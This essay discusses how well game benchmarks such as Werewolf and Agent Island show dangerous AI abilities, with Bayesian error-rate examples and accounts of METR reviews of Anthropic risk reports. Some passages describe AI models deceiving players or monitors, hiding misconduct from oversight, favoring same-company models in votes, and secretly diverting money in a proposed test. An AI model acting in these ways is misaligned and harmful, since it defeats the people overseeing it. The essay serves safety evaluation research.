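Without a study like that, a risk assessor has to decide how much weight to give the existing game results. The assessor has to interpret good and bad results separately, because a model can win without the ability the game is supposed to test and can lose despite having it.

### What a win and a loss each show

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, such as deceiving people for weeks without getting caught, and tests it with a game. A model with the ability might still fail 40% of the time, perhaps because the harness loses its notes. A model without it might fail 95% of the time. If the model fails, Bayes' rule gives

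chance of the ability after a failure = (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 15%

The failure halves the probability, which isn't very reassuring if the ability could enable a catastrophe. Now suppose that better elicitation means a capable model would fail only 5% of the time. The same failure then lowers the probability to

(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 2%

A failure under good elicitation is stronger evidence because there are fewer other explanations for it. Elicitation matters much less when interpreting a success, as the first two rows of this table show.

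| Test | Capable model passes | Incapable model passes | Chance of the ability after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor elicitation | 60% | 5% | 84% | 15% |
| Good elicitation | 95% | 5% | 89% | 2% |
| Poor elicitation, with a shortcut | 60% | 30% | 46% | 20% |

A success is weaker evidence when an incapable model can often win by some other route, such as a remembered walkthrough or one overpowered card. In the last row, which shows this case, a pass leaves close to even odds that the model has the ability. An assessor should therefore look for shortcuts before relying on a win, and for obstacles unrelated to the ability before relying on a loss.

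Playing more games helps if capable models fail through bad luck. If a capable model has a 40% chance of failing each game independently, five failures in a row lower the probability that the model is capable to about 0.6%. But if there is instead a 40% chance that the harness doesn't suit the model, a capable model could fail all five games for that same reason, and the probability is still about 18%. Extra games also give an incapable model more chances to get lucky. If the assessor counts any win in five games as a pass, a pass raises the probability to only 65%, compared with 84% for a pass in a single game.

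All these rates are invented, and a real assessor would find the 40% especially hard to estimate. It depends partly on obstacles that elicitation can remove and partly on how much the game differs from the dangerous ability. A model that could run a long fraud by email might still be poor at Werewolf, where it has to handle several suspicious players at once. A better harness wouldn't remove that difference, so a game that is very unlike the harm may never justify the 2% in the table.

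In July, Epoch AI reported that models didn't learn from practice at Earthborne Rangers, but it similarly cautioned that it might have missed a fairly simple way to get better play. It had informally tried letting models run code and using the companies' own coding harnesses, without significant gains, but had not yet tried giving models transcripts of expert play.

The finding was out of date within months anyway, because newer models did learn. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, part of the early failure came from the harness, and in Blood on the Clocktower a new model far outplayed one seven months older. A failure can therefore stop being reassuring when somebody elicits the same model better or a better model comes out. An assessment that relies on a failure should give the model, the setup and the date.

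### Why the absence of an ability matters

Evidence that models lack dangerous capabilities is important because some of the main arguments that current models are safe depend on it. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training contributed less to their confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

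The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal report, so it isn't a full independent test. METR has used this kind of argument before, though. METR (2025) thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory be engaging in some misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would miss, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

If a low-risk conclusion depends on what models can't do, it becomes weaker as they improve, even if nothing else about them gets worse. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covered the risk that AI systems would take over AI research. METR, which had much more access for this review, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

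Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its misalignment argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs. Much of the later argument depends on this claim, because a clean record is good evidence that a model behaves well only if the model can't hide misconduct. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the argument that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

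Hidden-role games test whether a model can hide what it is doing, so failure at them could support Anthropic's claim, but only if a model with covert capabilities would probably have won. That is doubtful. A wolf in Werewolf has to convince players who know there is a liar among them that it is innocent. A model hiding misconduct at work faces monitors that may read its reasoning and check its code, and it may never have to defend itself in conversation. Success in the game would therefore be stronger evidence of risk than failure would be of safety.

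### The evidence in recent assessments

Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model could do in the real world. Anthropic's August report, for example, updates its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Reviewers must judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and their evidence can be informal.

For Claude Opus 4.6, most tests of autonomy had become too easy to be useful. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff to argue that the model couldn't automate research. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence, partly because it was small and because of the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, which matters more in a sample this small.

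METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the same model, METR also gained confidence from several weeks of public use without major incidents.

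Public use elicits a model's capabilities on a large scale, because many customers try to get as much as possible out of it in settings no tester thought of. If Opus 4.6 could have automated a field of research, one of them would probably have noticed. The absence of reports is weaker evidence about covert misconduct, which users may not notice. Evidence from public use also comes too late to help a company decide whether to release a model.

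When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September release, it relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. A game score could easily be one item in such a long list, and it would be reasonable to give it little weight unless somebody had shown how it relates to the threshold.

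### Agent Island and the missing danger line

Another problem with rating models against each other is that no point on the scale corresponds to danger. *Agent Island* (Murphy, May 2026) presents a good example, a game for seven AI players modeled on the television show *Survivor*. In each of five rounds, the players talk privately in pairs, make speeches to the group, and vote one player out. The last two make final speeches, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. A good player therefore has to survive the votes without making too many enemies.

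Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and gave each model a skill number, λ, based on who won. The model behind Elo ratings extends easily to seven players:

chance of winning = player's λ / sum of all seven players' λ

GPT-5.5 had the highest skill, 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10. Murphy expected GPT-5.5 to win about 64% of pairings between the two. Against six players with a skill of 1, it would win 5.64 / (5.64 + 6), or about 48% of games, compared with about 14% if all seven players were equal.

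Like Elo ratings, these ratings measure only relative strength, so GPT-5.5 could be the best of 49 poor persuaders or more persuasive than any human lawyer. If every model became twice as persuasive, the ratings wouldn't change. Murphy designed the game so that a new model can always beat the current leader, which makes the benchmark unlikely to become too easy. But an open-ended scale also has no fixed mark that an assessor could use as a threshold.

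The ratings also depend partly on who votes. Models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company than models from other companies were. The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and too small to distinguish from chance for Anthropic finalists. The game hides the players' identities, so the models may prefer arguments that resemble their own. This bias can't easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, since both come from OpenAI, but it may have inflated OpenAI's lead over other companies.

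One published game raises the related doubt that speeches that win over language models might impress people less. A player complained that two rivals were explaining what they would vote against in nearly identical phrases, and called this coordination disguised as principle. One of the rivals had openly said in its speech that the two had agreed on a common standard. Three of the five players then voted out the one who had complained, and the rival who had admitted to the agreement went on to win. The winner's speeches were full of references to "auditable" reasons and "falsifiable" standards, which seem to have appealed to the other language models.

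### What human and fixed opponents add

Human players would give the scale a reference point. If experienced negotiators joined the games and averaged a skill of 3, GPT-5.5 would beat one of them in about 65% of pairings. An assessor could then say that in May 2026 a model was more persuasive in this game than experienced negotiators. Murphy left people out partly for safety, since the same games could help someone develop persuasive AI. That choice is understandable, but it removes the most useful comparison for judging the risk to people.

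Even if people played the game too, the assessor would still have to connect their skill to harm. Beating the average volunteer shows little about a model's ability to commit fraud if most volunteers couldn't commit fraud themselves. A better comparison would be with people who have the skills the crime requires, such as professional salespeople or investigators who pose as criminals. If a model persuaded people as well as they do, the assessor could at least say that a lack of persuasive skill no longer prevented it from committing the fraud.

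Fixed opponents make results comparable over time. Testers could have every new model play against the same six unchanged models, each with a skill of 1. If GPT-5.5 won 48% of those games and a successor won 80%, the successor's skill would be 24 on the same scale, because 24 / (24 + 6) is 0.8. That would be progress against those opponents, regardless of how other models had changed. But fixed opponents eventually become too easy, and a developer can train a model to exploit their particular weaknesses, as happened with the Go program trained against KataGo.

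Some games are scored without relative ratings. In Earthborne Rangers, a score is the number of objectives completed, which doesn't depend on who else has played. Epoch AI's rough guess is that new human players would complete between zero and eight on their first attempt, so an assessor can say that a model that completes eight plays like a good beginner. This doesn't identify a danger threshold, because nobody knows how many objectives correspond to learning a dangerous skill.

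### Early warnings and realistic tasks

Researchers who favor games can reasonably argue that games provide early warning. Murphy expects AI agents to gain more resources and authority, and to meet other agents whose goals conflict with theirs. A game can show how they would behave before anyone gives them real power, which a fixed list of questions can't do. The players in Agent Island take no real-world actions and affect no outsiders. Murphy accepts that the low stakes limit what the games show, since the models receive no explicit reward for winning and might behave differently if more depended on the result.

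The error rates above give some support to using games as early warnings. Suppose testers ran a game with poor elicitation on 100 models, 30 of which had a dangerous ability. On average, the game would flag 18 of those 30 and between three and four of the other 70. Most of the flagged models would deserve closer testing, and the testers would have found them with little effort. But the game would miss the other 12 dangerous models, so a company that did closer testing only on flagged models would overlook two-fifths of the dangerous ones.

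Closer testing usually means using tasks that resemble the feared harm. METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5 in June show why such tasks are useful. To test whether the model could automate research and development, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of which involved research, and on a more open-ended research task. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had evaluated had solved. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in the open-ended task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

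Those mistakes are informative because they would also spoil the work METR was worried about. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. To draw a similar conclusion from a mistake in Civilization VI, an assessor would first have to argue that the model would make the same kind of mistake in a research project.

However, METR couldn't set an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities from these tasks and said it would need more hard ones that were ready to use. METR's conclusion also relied on trends in earlier models and some information from Anthropic. Realistic tasks are therefore not enough on their own, because they take a lot of work to build and a strong model can run out of hard ones. Competitive games rarely stop being difficult, since better models also make better opponents.

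The two approaches can overlap. One of METR's tests for Mythos 5.1 was a restricted version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest in AI research. It has a score and a winner, like a game, but the players do the kind of work METR wants to measure. METR has also built a prototype test in which an agent carries out a side task while a monitor tries to catch it. An impostor in Among Us does much the same when it pretends to work on the ship, but an assessor needs far fewer assumptions to apply METR's version to a company's real monitors.

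Games seem most useful for deciding which models to examine first, and realistic tasks for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. If a model fails a game but passes a realistic test of the same ability, the assessor should trust the realistic test, because linking its result to the harm requires fewer assumptions.

### Designing a more informative game

A game is more informative when capable models nearly always pass and incapable ones nearly always fail, so designers can look for changes that make capable models pass more often or incapable ones fail more often.

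To help capable models pass, testers could run the game in several harnesses, including one built by a team whose job is to raise the score, and count the best result. If a model fails because it can't read the board or give legal moves, testers shouldn't take that as evidence that it can't plan or deceive. Counting the best result also gives weak models more chances to pass by luck, so testers should rerun the best-scoring harness on new games before recording a pass.

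Designers could keep incapable models from passing by announcing rule changes just before the test, as suggested for Slay the Spire, or by removing the ability under test, as suggested for Blood on the Clocktower. In Agent Island, they could replace a player's speeches with neutral ones and leave its votes unchanged.

The designers should also set the pass mark before seeing any results, based on the performance of human players whose skills are relevant to the harm. Otherwise they would be tempted to move the mark once a popular model had passed it.

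Making the game more like the harm is harder. For deception, the targets shouldn't know that one of the players is likely to lie, and the model should have an honest way to do well. The model should have to maintain the lie for days, through checks that change without warning. A simulated office could meet these conditions. The agent would have ordinary duties and, in some runs, a secret instruction to divert money. Human participants would report their suspicions each day and learn the full purpose afterwards. Such a game would provide much better evidence than Werewolf, but it would cost far more and be very close to a realistic task.

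The easy improvements should therefore come first. Running a second harness, keeping a set of fixed opponents and choosing the pass mark in advance would each make the results of a game like Agent Island much more informative, without turning the game into a simulated office.

Any of these games can become less useful as a test once it is public. Epoch AI thinks focused training could plausibly raise scores on Earthborne Rangers and similar games, and that AI companies probably haven't made it a priority. If a company did train a model on such a game, the model's score could improve far more than its other skills, as happened with the small model that practiced Tetris.

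Murphy considers Agent Island more resistant to this problem because the opponents adapt and there is no answer key to memorize. But Murphy also published the game logs, which include the speeches, the votes and the reasons for them. A developer could use these logs to train a model on which speeches win. The model might become more persuasive, in which case its higher rating would be accurate and the benchmark would have helped create the ability it measures. Or the model might learn only which phrases win votes from other language models, and its rating would rise without any increase in its ability to persuade people.

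Realistic tasks have the same weakness. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, have public solutions and so have almost certainly entered models' training data. The article couldn't establish how many of these are among the 97 HCAST tasks in the benchmark it criticizes. Generated games take little work to produce, so their designers could publish a few examples and use new versions for each assessment. They would have to show that the versions were equally hard before comparing the scores.
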